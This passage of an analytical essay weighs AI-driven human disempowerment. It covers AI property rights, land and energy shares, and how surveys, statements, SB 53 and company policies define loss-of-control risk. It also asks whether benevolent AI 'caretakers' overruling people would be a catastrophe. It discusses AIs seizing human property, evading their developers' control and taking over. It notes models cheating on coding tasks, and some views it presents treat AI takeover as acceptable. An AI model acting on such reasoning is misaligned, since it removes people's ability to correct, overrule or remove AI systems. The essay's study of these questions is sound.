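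The example is weak in one respect, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people. A leak takes wealth away from humanity only if AIs can keep what leaks, legally or not. If every AI belonged to someone, the gains would go to founders and managers, as they do now. Beren admits that companies have little economic incentive to build AIs that work entirely for themselves, and he wants governments to prevent such AIs. He thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies granting AIs a little more independence each year.

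His last reason doesn't depend on who owns what. Shareholders already have little say in the firms they own, because managers know far more about the business and care more about any particular decision. If AIs ran the firms, people might keep all the shares and still be unable to tell what their companies were doing. Their income could last as long as the AIs chose to pay it. People would then have lost control over AI systems, which is a kind of control they could have had even though nobody steers the economy.

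### Claims that someone has to respect

Owning something is of little use if a stronger party can take it. Yudkowsky, in a line Zvi quotes, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* mocks the idea that shares in OpenAI could one day buy moons and galaxies, and blames it on a lack of imagination. A passage added later puts the reader in the place of a superintelligence that can keep the universe or hand it over to the people who made the superintelligence and might replace it.

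A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* defended, as one possibility among several, the idea that money might keep its value after superintelligence. AI companies already train their systems to follow a written specification, which roughly requires them to serve their users well and obey the law. If this training succeeded, a superintelligence might behave like a very good remote worker. Money might then survive, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system. Others replied that today's models still cheat on programming tasks despite such training, and that new elites have often used technological change to push out old ones.

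Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, thinks that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on existing laws, contracts and property rights surviving, so AIs must have reasons of their own to uphold them. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes giving AIs such reasons by letting them own property, which they could lose in a rebellion. If AIs took everything people had, each AI would also have to wonder whether it was next, and there would be less to buy, since others would stop working and investing. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, likewise treats basic private-law rights for AIs as a foundation for other regulation. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi said he believes his approach is the best one, but cut that claim from his essay because he had not argued for it.

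His argument works if AIs cannot easily treat human property as a special case. Zvi suspects that they can, and that they might agree to take what people own while respecting each other's property. American settlers similarly took land from Native Americans for generations and still trusted the deeds to land they bought from each other. AIs would have less reason to think their own property was safe if the line between humans and AIs were blurred, for example because many firms had both human and AI owners.

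Letting AIs own property could therefore make human property safer but reduce the human share. Suppose the total grows from 100 to 100,000. If the law forbids AIs to own anything, people have a claim to all of it, but assume only a 10 per cent chance that AIs will respect that claim. If AIs may own property, the human share falls to 1 per cent, but assume a 90 per cent chance that people keep it. In both cases, assume people otherwise get nothing.

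| Rule | Human claim | Chance that it holds | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people may own property | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| AIs may own property too | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |

The first rule is better on average, but it leaves people with nothing nine times out of ten. Under the second, they would very probably be ten times as rich as they are today. Anyone who mainly wants to be sure of a decent life should choose the second rule, unless they think Assadi is wrong about the odds.

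### Land and energy

Kulveit and colleagues fear that AIs could outbid people for necessities. Economic growth would not prevent this, because an economy could produce a thousand times as much software without gaining any more land. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5 per cent of the world's income today. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world and technology has little left to improve.

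People's share of income limits how much of the Earth they could keep. If people receive a share s of all income and natural resources earn a share n, people can own at most s/n of those resources, since owning more would bring in more than s. If s is 1 per cent and n is 5 per cent, people could own up to 20 per cent of the land. If n is 100 per cent, they could own at most 1 per cent, however much the economy had grown. Crops now cover about a tenth of the world's land, so 20 per cent would be enough to feed people, but 1 per cent would be enough only with much better ways of making food.

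AI buyers would not bid up the price of everything. Trammell and Patel doubt that quadrillionaires will want the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City, and they note that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A family that traded its house for that land now might be much safer in a world of robot factories, though it would still need somewhere to live. People could also secure land collectively by passing laws that keep enough farmland off the market, which would protect them for as long as the AIs obeyed the law.

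The easiest resource claim to defend is that people will have less food or energy than they have now. This claim doesn't depend on any view about who is in charge of history. It holds only if the AIs, or the people who own them, care too little to leave enough for everyone else.

### Earth for people, the galaxy for AIs

AIs might not want Earth's farmland if they could get everything else. In Bales's example of a civilisation that AIs build across the Milky Way, humans keep most of the Earth and lose nothing they now hold. People could also become much richer, since the sun delivers thousands of times as much energy to the Earth as they use today. But the galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars and humanity would have only one planet, so in relative terms its loss would be about as large as it could be.

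Bales considers whether humanity has lost power because it has no say in the overall course of civilisation, or still has power because people can run a flourishing society. He leaves this partly open, but thinks that the less desirable the outcome is, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment.

Bales offers some considerations that could help settle the question. The outcome looks better if the AIs built something good out there. The answer also depends on whether we ask before or after the AIs exist. He imagines a society in which people and AIs live together and AIs hold most of the control. If the AIs mattered morally and greatly outnumbered people, that might be a just arrangement once they existed, but it wouldn't follow that people today should create them.

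His other consideration is whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it calls for vast resources to go to good ends whenever they can. Losing the galaxy hardly matters if one planet of good lives is enough, but it is a disaster if every further good life matters just as much, unless the AIs fill the galaxy with something equally valuable. On the second view, step 3 of the resource argument can be true even if nobody on Earth is worse off than today, because humanity would lose resources that it never had but could have had.

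### People born before 1960

A group's share of the world's wealth can shrink to almost nothing without anything having gone wrong. In 1960, people born before that year owned everything in the world. By about 2080 they will own almost nothing, and nobody regards this as a catastrophe. Some people who doubt that AI is a great danger think humanity's share could shrink in the same way, and they would worry only if people suffered more than usual in the process.

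One reply is that the people who took over were the children and grandchildren of those they replaced. Their elders brought them up, taught them their languages, passed on many of their values, and gave them much of the wealth through gifts and bequests. People born after 1960 mostly want their parents to be comfortable, and they pay taxes for their parents' pensions and hospitals. But they are not entirely safe successors, since they could vote to cut medical spending for the old or to tax old people's savings.

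The comparison also leaves out a difference between a generation and a species. A generation loses its share because its members die, as they would have anyway. Humanity need not end, so the deaths of its members do not require it to give up its property. If it did give up most of its property, a child born in 2150 would start life with the small share that earlier people had left, and so would that child's grandchildren.

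A reader who commented on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* thinks that AIs could be our successors in much the same sense as children. The reader suggests that, on a moral view that does not favor one species, AIs able to act for themselves may deserve control over the future just as human children do, which would make a peaceful and gradual decline in humanity's position much less troubling. The reader adds that the aristocracy could in theory have held back the Industrial Revolution to keep its rank for a few more decades, but few people now wish it had.

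AIs do learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they may inherit something from us. But they could still have goals that conflict with ours, and the argument for catastrophe assumes that they will. Treating them as our children assumes that this premise is false. The example of 1960 does show that a fall in s is not bad in itself. How bad it is depends on who gains the share and what they want, so the resource argument needs the premise about misalignment as much as the arguments about survival do.

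### Does influence bring control back?

People's comfort depends mainly on their total resources, H, but their influence over anything that others also want to decide depends mainly on their share, s. Zvi would be delighted to have a thousand times his present wealth and a family that never aged, even if somebody else owned galaxies. But he accepts that wealth turns into political power, and what a person can do with political power depends on what others have. People with ten times today's wealth would live very well, but they would lose every lobbying contest in which AIs spent 99 times as much.

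A critic might now suspect that "influence" is just a new name for control, and that people never had it either. An election shows the difference. In an electorate of ten million, no voter decides the result, and one vote almost never changes it. The electorate as a whole may not have a goal. Suppose that three equal groups of voters rank three parties in these orders:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
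|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In an election between three parties, two-thirds of the voters can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, a puzzle Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whichever party wins, two-thirds of the voters would have preferred the same other party. These voters cannot set a goal together, so they are not in control in Chin and colleagues' sense. The result still depends on how they vote. If officials discarded the ballots and chose the winner themselves, the voters would lose real influence, though none of them had ever controlled the country.

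Voters, however, want more than for outcomes to depend on their votes. If an AI government always did the opposite of what most people voted for, or used the ballots only to generate random numbers, the outcome would still change whenever people voted differently. By the plain definition, people would have a great deal of influence, but not the kind they value. They value voting because it makes an outcome more likely when more of them want it.

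This brings back a form of control, though a much weaker one than steering. What people want affects what they get, but the link can be loose, and people needn't agree on anything or foresee where they will end up. The nudges that Lee recommends depend on such a link, as do everyday acts like buying bread. Critics who say that nobody steers history have given no reason to doubt that this link exists.

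The link could survive the loss of people's wealth. Beren expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power, and voting could in principle remain a human right. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, however, Carvalho (2025) explores the chance that AI will radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, though he thinks this is less likely than AI creating abundance and unprecedented freedom.

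Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if workers were no longer needed. In their view, real power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production, and new weapons may spread that ability widely. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now must get at the gym. With some imagination, people might likewise arrange to keep enough power to demand a say in the laws.

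Kulveit finds this unconvincing. Trammell and Patel's example is engineered viruses, and he points out that these endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, it would also give such a state a reason to want fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no harm. Like a vote, a threat makes outcomes depend on what people choose, but only while the other side has something to fear.

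Some claims about resources need no idea of control beyond ordinary ownership, while others depend on the link between what people want and what happens.

| Claim | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| People will have less food, land or energy than now. | Amounts only |
| AIs will take what people own. | Amounts, plus a reason to think that AIs will not respect property |
| People will own firms that they cannot understand or direct. | Control over AI systems |
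| People will be richer but will have almost no say. | Influence that follows what people want |
| AIs will settle the galaxy while people keep the Earth. | The same influence, over places where people have never had any |

The last claim looks the most vulnerable to the objection that people cannot lose what they never had, since no human choice has yet affected a distant star. But a good deal of what will happen around other stars may currently depend on human choices, even though nobody is in a position to plan it. AIs will not settle the galaxy unless people build them, and what they do there will depend partly on how people build them.

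## How do surveys, public statements and laws word the threat?

A survey question, petition or law usually has only a sentence or two to describe what people might lose to AI. Some of these sentences are about control, some are about death, and others set a threshold in deaths or dollars.

The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About a tenth replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Their mean estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction,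 or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 18.3 per cent. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

### With and without "inability to control"

The survey gives each respondent one of three versions of this question at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and ask about something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the time limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part.

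| Version | Answers | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says that one question had a median of 10 per cent and the others 5 per cent. The question with the 10 per cent median must be the control version, because that median requires at least half of the answers to be 10 per cent or more.

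These medians are inconsistent. If humanity died out because people could not control AI systems, then AI advances would have caused its extinction. The control version therefore describes one way for the general version to come true, and there are others, such as Nielsen's cultist, whose AI does exactly what he asks. The control version should be no more probable than the general one, but its median was twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, since nobody answered both versions. But it makes no sense to quote 10 per cent as researchers' estimate of extinction through loss of control and 5 per cent as their estimate of extinction caused by AI in any way.

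The doubling also exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. The shares in the last column differ by just four points. If the wording made no difference, groups of this size would still show a gap that large about one time in ten. However, the 2022 survey had produced the same two medians, from 149 and 162 answers. AI Impacts noted then that the narrower event had received the higher number, and suggested that the cause was either noise or a well-known bias in how people judge probabilities.

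The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this bias in 1982 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, because the invasion made the break easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control" may similarly suggest a story, in which people build a machine, it stops obeying and they die, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one themselves.

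Some respondents may also have read the control version as assuming that people will be unable to control AI, and estimated only how likely this would be to end in disaster. That probability could reasonably be higher than the probability of a disaster from AI overall. On either explanation, a survey that used only the control version would probably have overstated how worried researchers were.

Control here means control over AI systems, so a researcher could agree with Lee that nobody directs the evolution of technology and still answer without having to give a low number.

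In the 2024 survey, the mean across all three versions was 18.2 per cent, from 1,489 answers, according to Portfolio. The general version had a mean of 18.3 per cent, so the other two must have averaged about 18 per cent. Either the wording no longer made much difference to the mean, or the control version raised it and the hundred-year limit lowered it by about as much.

### Extinction or disempowerment

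All three versions ask about extinction and severe disempowerment together, so the answers cannot show how many researchers expect extinction. Another question in the 2023 survey gives some indication. Grace and colleagues asked everyone to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes. On average, respondents gave 9 per cent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent for the general question about extinction or disempowerment.

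If everyone thought severe and permanent disempowerment was extremely bad, the 9 per cent should have been at least as high as the 16.2. Respondents had to spread 100 points over five outcomes, which may have lowered the first figure. Some researchers may also not think disempowerment would be so bad. A reader in a forum discussion, *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, suggested that such answers would be consistent if some people thought severe disempowerment was good, but then noticed that the dispute was about a different pair of questions.

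The researchers also seemed less concerned about humans losing influence than about a disaster. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 of them eleven scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. When the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh. AIs with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth, behind people spending less time with one another. False information, such as deepfakes, came first. Grace and colleagues note that their data cannot show whether people found a scenario concerning because they thought it especially likely or especially bad.

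Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey for asking about extinction in this way. Grace's *FAQ* answers part of the criticism. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. People already worried about AI are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the question itself could still have suggested the idea to respondents.

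The choice of respondents can affect survey results far more than whether the question mentions control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey that put a slightly changed version of the general question to the audience of an event about AI risk at Harvard University. These people had chosen to attend, and their mean answer before the event began was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean.

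### Counting the dead

Forecasters need questions that someone could later settle, so they tend to ask about deaths. For its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Neither definition mentions control, and neither would cover an AI takeover that left everyone alive.

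Grace and colleagues report median estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. AI experts gave 3 per cent, experts on nuclear and biological risks 2 per cent, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally 4.75 per cent. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the deaths of one person in ten rather than nearly everyone, superforecasters gave about 2 per cent and AI experts 12 per cent, at least four times their estimates for extinction.

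The AI experts' 3 per cent is lower than the 5 per cent that AI Impacts found for the next hundred years, as we should expect if some of the 5 per cent covers disempowerment without death. But the comparison is only suggestive, because one sample was small and the other large, and different people answered more than a year apart.

Even a precise definition doesn't make people's probability estimates reliable. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an experiment the institute published in 2023 on the risk of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The effect of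 mentioning control is tiny by comparison.

The institute has kept the threshold of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. It asked about an AI catastrophe of this size again in late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

Other researchers use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in three rounds of anonymous rating and discussion in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 risks to have a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Carlsmith estimates that Hurricane Katrina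 did about $170 billion of damage, which would exceed the $100 billion threshold. A reader could easily mistake this "more than 10 per cent" and the "10 per cent" in the AI Impacts survey for similar estimates of the same danger.

### Warnings to the public

Ordinary people distinguish losing control of AI from being destroyed by it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. So at least a tenth of respondents thought loss of control at least somewhat likely without thinking the same of destruction. The higher figure for control makes sense because YouGov asked about losing control, whatever it led to.

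The best-known public warning is about survival alone. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says in part: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compares this risk only with other society-wide dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory could have been thinking of misaligned AI, a cultist using AI to make a virus, or a war that AI helped to start.

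The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign. But it is cautious about linking loss of control to extinction, noting that computer viruses have long spread in ways that nobody can fully reverse, and the internet has not collapsed. It adds that researchers have described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only in broad terms, and that catastrophes could happen without loss of control.

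The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, instead listed many worries, including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, threats to national security, possible extinction, and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably.

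That statement uses "control" in two senses. The demand that people develop superintelligence controllably is about control over AI systems. The control that people might lose, listed beside freedom and dignity, sounds more like a person's say over their own life, though a reader could take it to mean humanity's control over its future. A critic who objected to that last reading could remove "control" from the list and still have every other reason to sign.

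When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, several of his peers gave their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them:

- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent.
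- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent, without a date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

All of them concern extinction, but they answer different questions because their time limits and conditions vary. The 70 per cent would fall, perhaps by a lot, if Williams thought governments were likely to step in.

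Journalists sometimes turn a warning about loss of control into one about death. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano may well think that extinction could follow, but in his exchange with Soares he put the chance that billions of people would die after an AI takeover at about 50 per cent, so by his estimate loss of control need not lead to extinction.

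### Laws and company rules

Legislators need harms that a court could recognise. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is aimed at developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

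That last clause uses "control" in the narrow sense of whether an engineer can stop the model. Evasion alone is not a catastrophe, because the deaths or damage must also follow. SB 53 separately requires developers to report certain incidents, including a loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards, has a higher threshold. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI raises the separate concern that it could lose control of its own systems if AI speeds up AI research beyond what people can oversee.

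Other companies' policies focus more on control. Chin and colleagues report that xAI treats loss of control as one of two major risk categories, alongside malicious use, and tests its models for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. Google DeepMind considers models that could undermine human control, and Meta considers failures in its ability to understand and oversee its systems. All three companies are concerned about particular AI systems that their staff are supposed to be able to correct.

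| Source | What counts | Role of control over AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Evading control is one of the listed behaviours |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | A separate worry, outside the definition of harm |
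| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of losses | None in the definition |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A tenth of humanity dead within five years; for extinction, fewer than 5,000 people left | None |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | The cause in one version out of three |
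| Center for AI Safety | Extinction | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | A list of harms, from obsolescence to extinction | A condition for lifting the ban |

None of these definitions requires humanity to have been in control of its future. The closest is "disempowerment", which under Bales's definitions can mean a loss of influence or of the power to live well.

The thresholds also imply very different dollar values for a life. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of people gives $20 million per person for SB 53, something like $100 million for OpenAI and $100,000 for the panel of 272 experts. American government agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the experts' financial threshold is far easier to reach than their threshold for deaths, and much of the risk they describe may be a risk of very large financial losses.

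Counting deaths and dollars makes a law easier to apply, but it leaves out slow or peaceful changes. Suppose AIs grew rich by selling people things they wanted, until people owned 1 per cent of the economy and no government needed to listen to people. This would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, because no single incident would have killed 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property. It also would not be severe harm under OpenAI's framework, unless someone counted people's lost share of the economy as damage.

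## Would it be a catastrophe if people lived well but decided nothing?

A future could stay below all those thresholds, with nobody killed or poor, and still leave people without a say in it. Suppose that by 2150 AI systems run the world's governments, companies and armies. People stay healthy until about 150, live in comfortable houses, work only if they want to, and choose their own friends, partners and religion. The AI systems decide everything that affects more than one household, such as where towns may grow, what the law forbids and whether anyone settles other planets. They are kind and honest, and they rarely make mistakes.

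Nobody chose this arrangement. The caretakers took over one task after another until people had no public decisions left to make. Nobody can leave, overrule the caretakers or end their rule. When a fishing town votes nine to one to keep its harbour open, the caretakers patiently explain that the fish stocks will not last, and close it. Ten years later the townspeople are better off, and most of them admit it.

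Someone who cares only about human survival would have no objection to a future in which people live well but decide nothing. Neither would someone who cares about welfare, unless having a say is itself part of a good life. People may even own more than anyone does today. If this future is a catastrophe, it must be because people don't make the decisions.

### A kind master

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control we might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that this would be a disaster even if our owners were kind.

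He relies on Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republicanism (the tradition in political thought, not the American party). On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect the other's interests as the other sees them, even if it never does interfere. A horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes isn't free, because the rider can pick up the reins at any moment. On this view the townspeople were unfree long before the caretakers closed their harbour, and would have been unfree even if the caretakers had left it open.

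Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, and that power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. The AI might do better if it acted like a civil service, asking people what they want and then doing it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks that citizens must also be able to remove a government that fails to convince them, and that the final check on any government is their ability to overthrow it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one.

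Sparrow admits that AI caretakers built so that they could never want to harm anyone would push republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and adds that if an AI's motives could never change, neither could its idea of what is good for us, which might be wrong.

Domination can also change how people behave. *Digital Domination* (2025) observes that a slave will often do what he expects his master to want, so the master controls him without having to act. Sparrow expects people to try to please powerful AIs in the same way, as dogs try to please us. He borrows Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. But people in the caretaker world might pass most of this test. After a century of kindness they may feel no fear, and flattering the caretakers would get them nothing. Sparrow's complaint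 would then be only about their standing, since domination would no longer affect how they felt or behaved.

I think Pettit establishes that people in the caretaker world are unfree in a sense that matters. It is harder to show that this would destroy most of the value of the future. In 1500 nearly everyone lived under a lord, a king, a husband or an owner whom they could not remove. Pettit would call them all dominated, and much of that domination was a terrible wrong, but the human future was still worth having.

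Morgan Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning applies to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him, so a person convinced by Sparrow should hope that God does not exist. Many people who value freedom hope the opposite. They could answer that God is perfectly good by definition, whereas we would have to find out whether the caretakers were. But Sparrow claimed that even perfect goodness is not enough, and this answer replaces that claim with a worry about our evidence that the caretakers are good.

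Luck also compares two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly AI to develop technology, grows decadent, and decides to wipe out any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, although the AI in it dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to step in for the right reasons.

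This example justifies a power to prevent atrocities, but the caretakers have much more power than that. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns the child with a cigarette. Closing a harbour against the wishes of nine-tenths of a town looks more like stopping the scolding. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold a power to prevent atrocities.

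### Reasons to welcome the caretakers

The review *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* favors handing decisions to aligned AIs, and compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. It gives much more weight to whether decisions are good for humans, or are what humans would have wanted, than to who makes them.

In the fishing town these two standards give different answers, at least at first. The closure was good for the townspeople but was not what they wanted, so it meets the second standard only if we ask what they would have wanted with better information, and the caretakers answer that question. The reviewer also has in mind a different world, where people still own great wealth and hold the formal positions of power, and everyone might have an AI that represents their political interests. The post is a good argument for delegating decisions, but it does not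 argue that people should give up the power to take those decisions back.

Control can also be bad. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm complains that writers on AI treat control as good because it keeps people safe, and losing it as bad because that puts them in danger. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a self-driving car obeys every spoken order, so if a passenger says "stop" on a motorway, the car stops there and causes a crash. Nyholm also thinks that some control is bad in itself. Controlling another adult as one controls a tool is wrong even if it does no further harm.

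If the caretakers were persons, giving humans complete power over them would be a wrong of the sort that Sparrow fears for us. Nyholm calls this a dilemma, because losing control of such AIs might be dangerous and keeping it might be immoral. He doubts that robots will ever be persons, though he thinks that dominating a machine made to look like a person would still be distasteful. But if it is wrong for one person to control another, as his principle holds, it is also wrong for caretakers who are persons to control adult humans. Avoiding this wrong on both sides would require some balance of power in which neither could do as it liked with the other.

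Carlsmith takes the interests of AIs more seriously than Nyholm does. He thinks sophisticated systems might have just claims to political rights, and he denies that humans have any deep right to power over the AIs they build. Carlsmith follows Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, and Ord uses "humanity" to include new kinds of moral agents that we might create. If the caretakers are such agents, a future they govern might fulfil humanity's potential even though people like us decide nothing.

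### Successors

Hanson goes further and questions why human rule should be the measure. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he suggests that we treat AIs as alien partly out of prejudice against metal minds, and partly out of a fear of change that grows with our ignorance. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that even without AI, we should expect our descendants to become more powerful than us and stop sharing our values. He asks whether, in that case, it can matter so much that some of them are made of metal.

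Carlsmith examines this view in one of his essays on otherness and control. He thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that AIs will share our values because people will train them to do human jobs. He is more interested in Hanson's claim that people ten generations from now may want things we would find worthless, because human values have changed mainly through competition, accident and new technology, and only a little through careful thought.

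One argument for leaving the future alone is that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us share their values. Carlsmith answers that this proves very little, because almost anyone who exists is glad that nobody arranged for someone else to exist instead, and even creatures that lived to cause suffering would be. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be glad that they did not control us. Perhaps Aristotle could have realized that slavery was wrong, and would then have been pleased that later generations abolished it. Hanson can't use this answer, since he thinks reason had little to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after understanding us perfectly, we should expect to be horrified by our own descendants, and that sounds like a reason to control the future more. Carlsmith accepts the logic but remains uneasy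 about controlling the values of people or AIs who come after us.

Hanson's argument weakens one reason for fearing the caretakers, because a future that humans rule could also turn out badly by our standards. But the argument does not make the caretakers' future any better. If the caretakers have rich lives of their own, and there are perhaps billions of them, then much of what is good in 2150 happens to them, and a human veto over everything they did could be an injustice. If they feel nothing, all the good in that world is in the lives of the people they look after. Carlsmith admits that we have very little idea how to tell which AIs matter morally, and a civilisation that had already handed over its power would have to hope it had guessed right.

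### Having a say as part of a good life

Someone who still thinks the caretaker world has lost something grave needs to explain what it lost without assuming that humanity used to steer its future. One answer is that people have an interest in running their own lives and communities.

Nyholm cites several philosophers in support of this. Immanuel Kant counts self-control as part of a person's inner worth, and Jeremy Waldron counts it as part of human dignity. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a good and dignified life requires, and she values them for their own sake. One is control over one's environment, meaning the ability to take part in politics, to work and to own property.

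People have had this sort of control in many places where nobody had much influence over the wider course of events. Farmers around Valencia have elected judges to settle disputes over irrigation water since the Middle Ages. They did not control Spain's future, let alone humanity's, but they decided who got water. In the caretaker world, people would keep a great deal of control over their private lives, though only for as long as the caretakers permitted it, and they would lose all institutions like the Valencia water court. People can therefore lose collective self-government even if humanity as a whole never governed itself.

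If self-determination is part of a good life, the caretaker world is not as good for its people as it first seemed, and an argument from welfare can say so after all. How much worse it is depends on how self-determination combines with the other good things in life. Let W stand for all the other good things and D for self-determination, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest view adds them, giving self-determination a weight w:

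V = (1 − w) × W + w × D

The caretaker world might have W = 1 and D = 0.1, since people still choose their friends and what they eat. If w, the weight on self-determination, is 0.1, the world scores 0.91, which is a loss but hardly a catastrophe. The world would lose more than half of its possible value only if self-determination had a weight of over 55 per cent, more than health, love, knowledge and everything else combined.

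Someone might instead think that other good things are worth little to people who do not run their own lives, which suggests multiplying:

V = W × D
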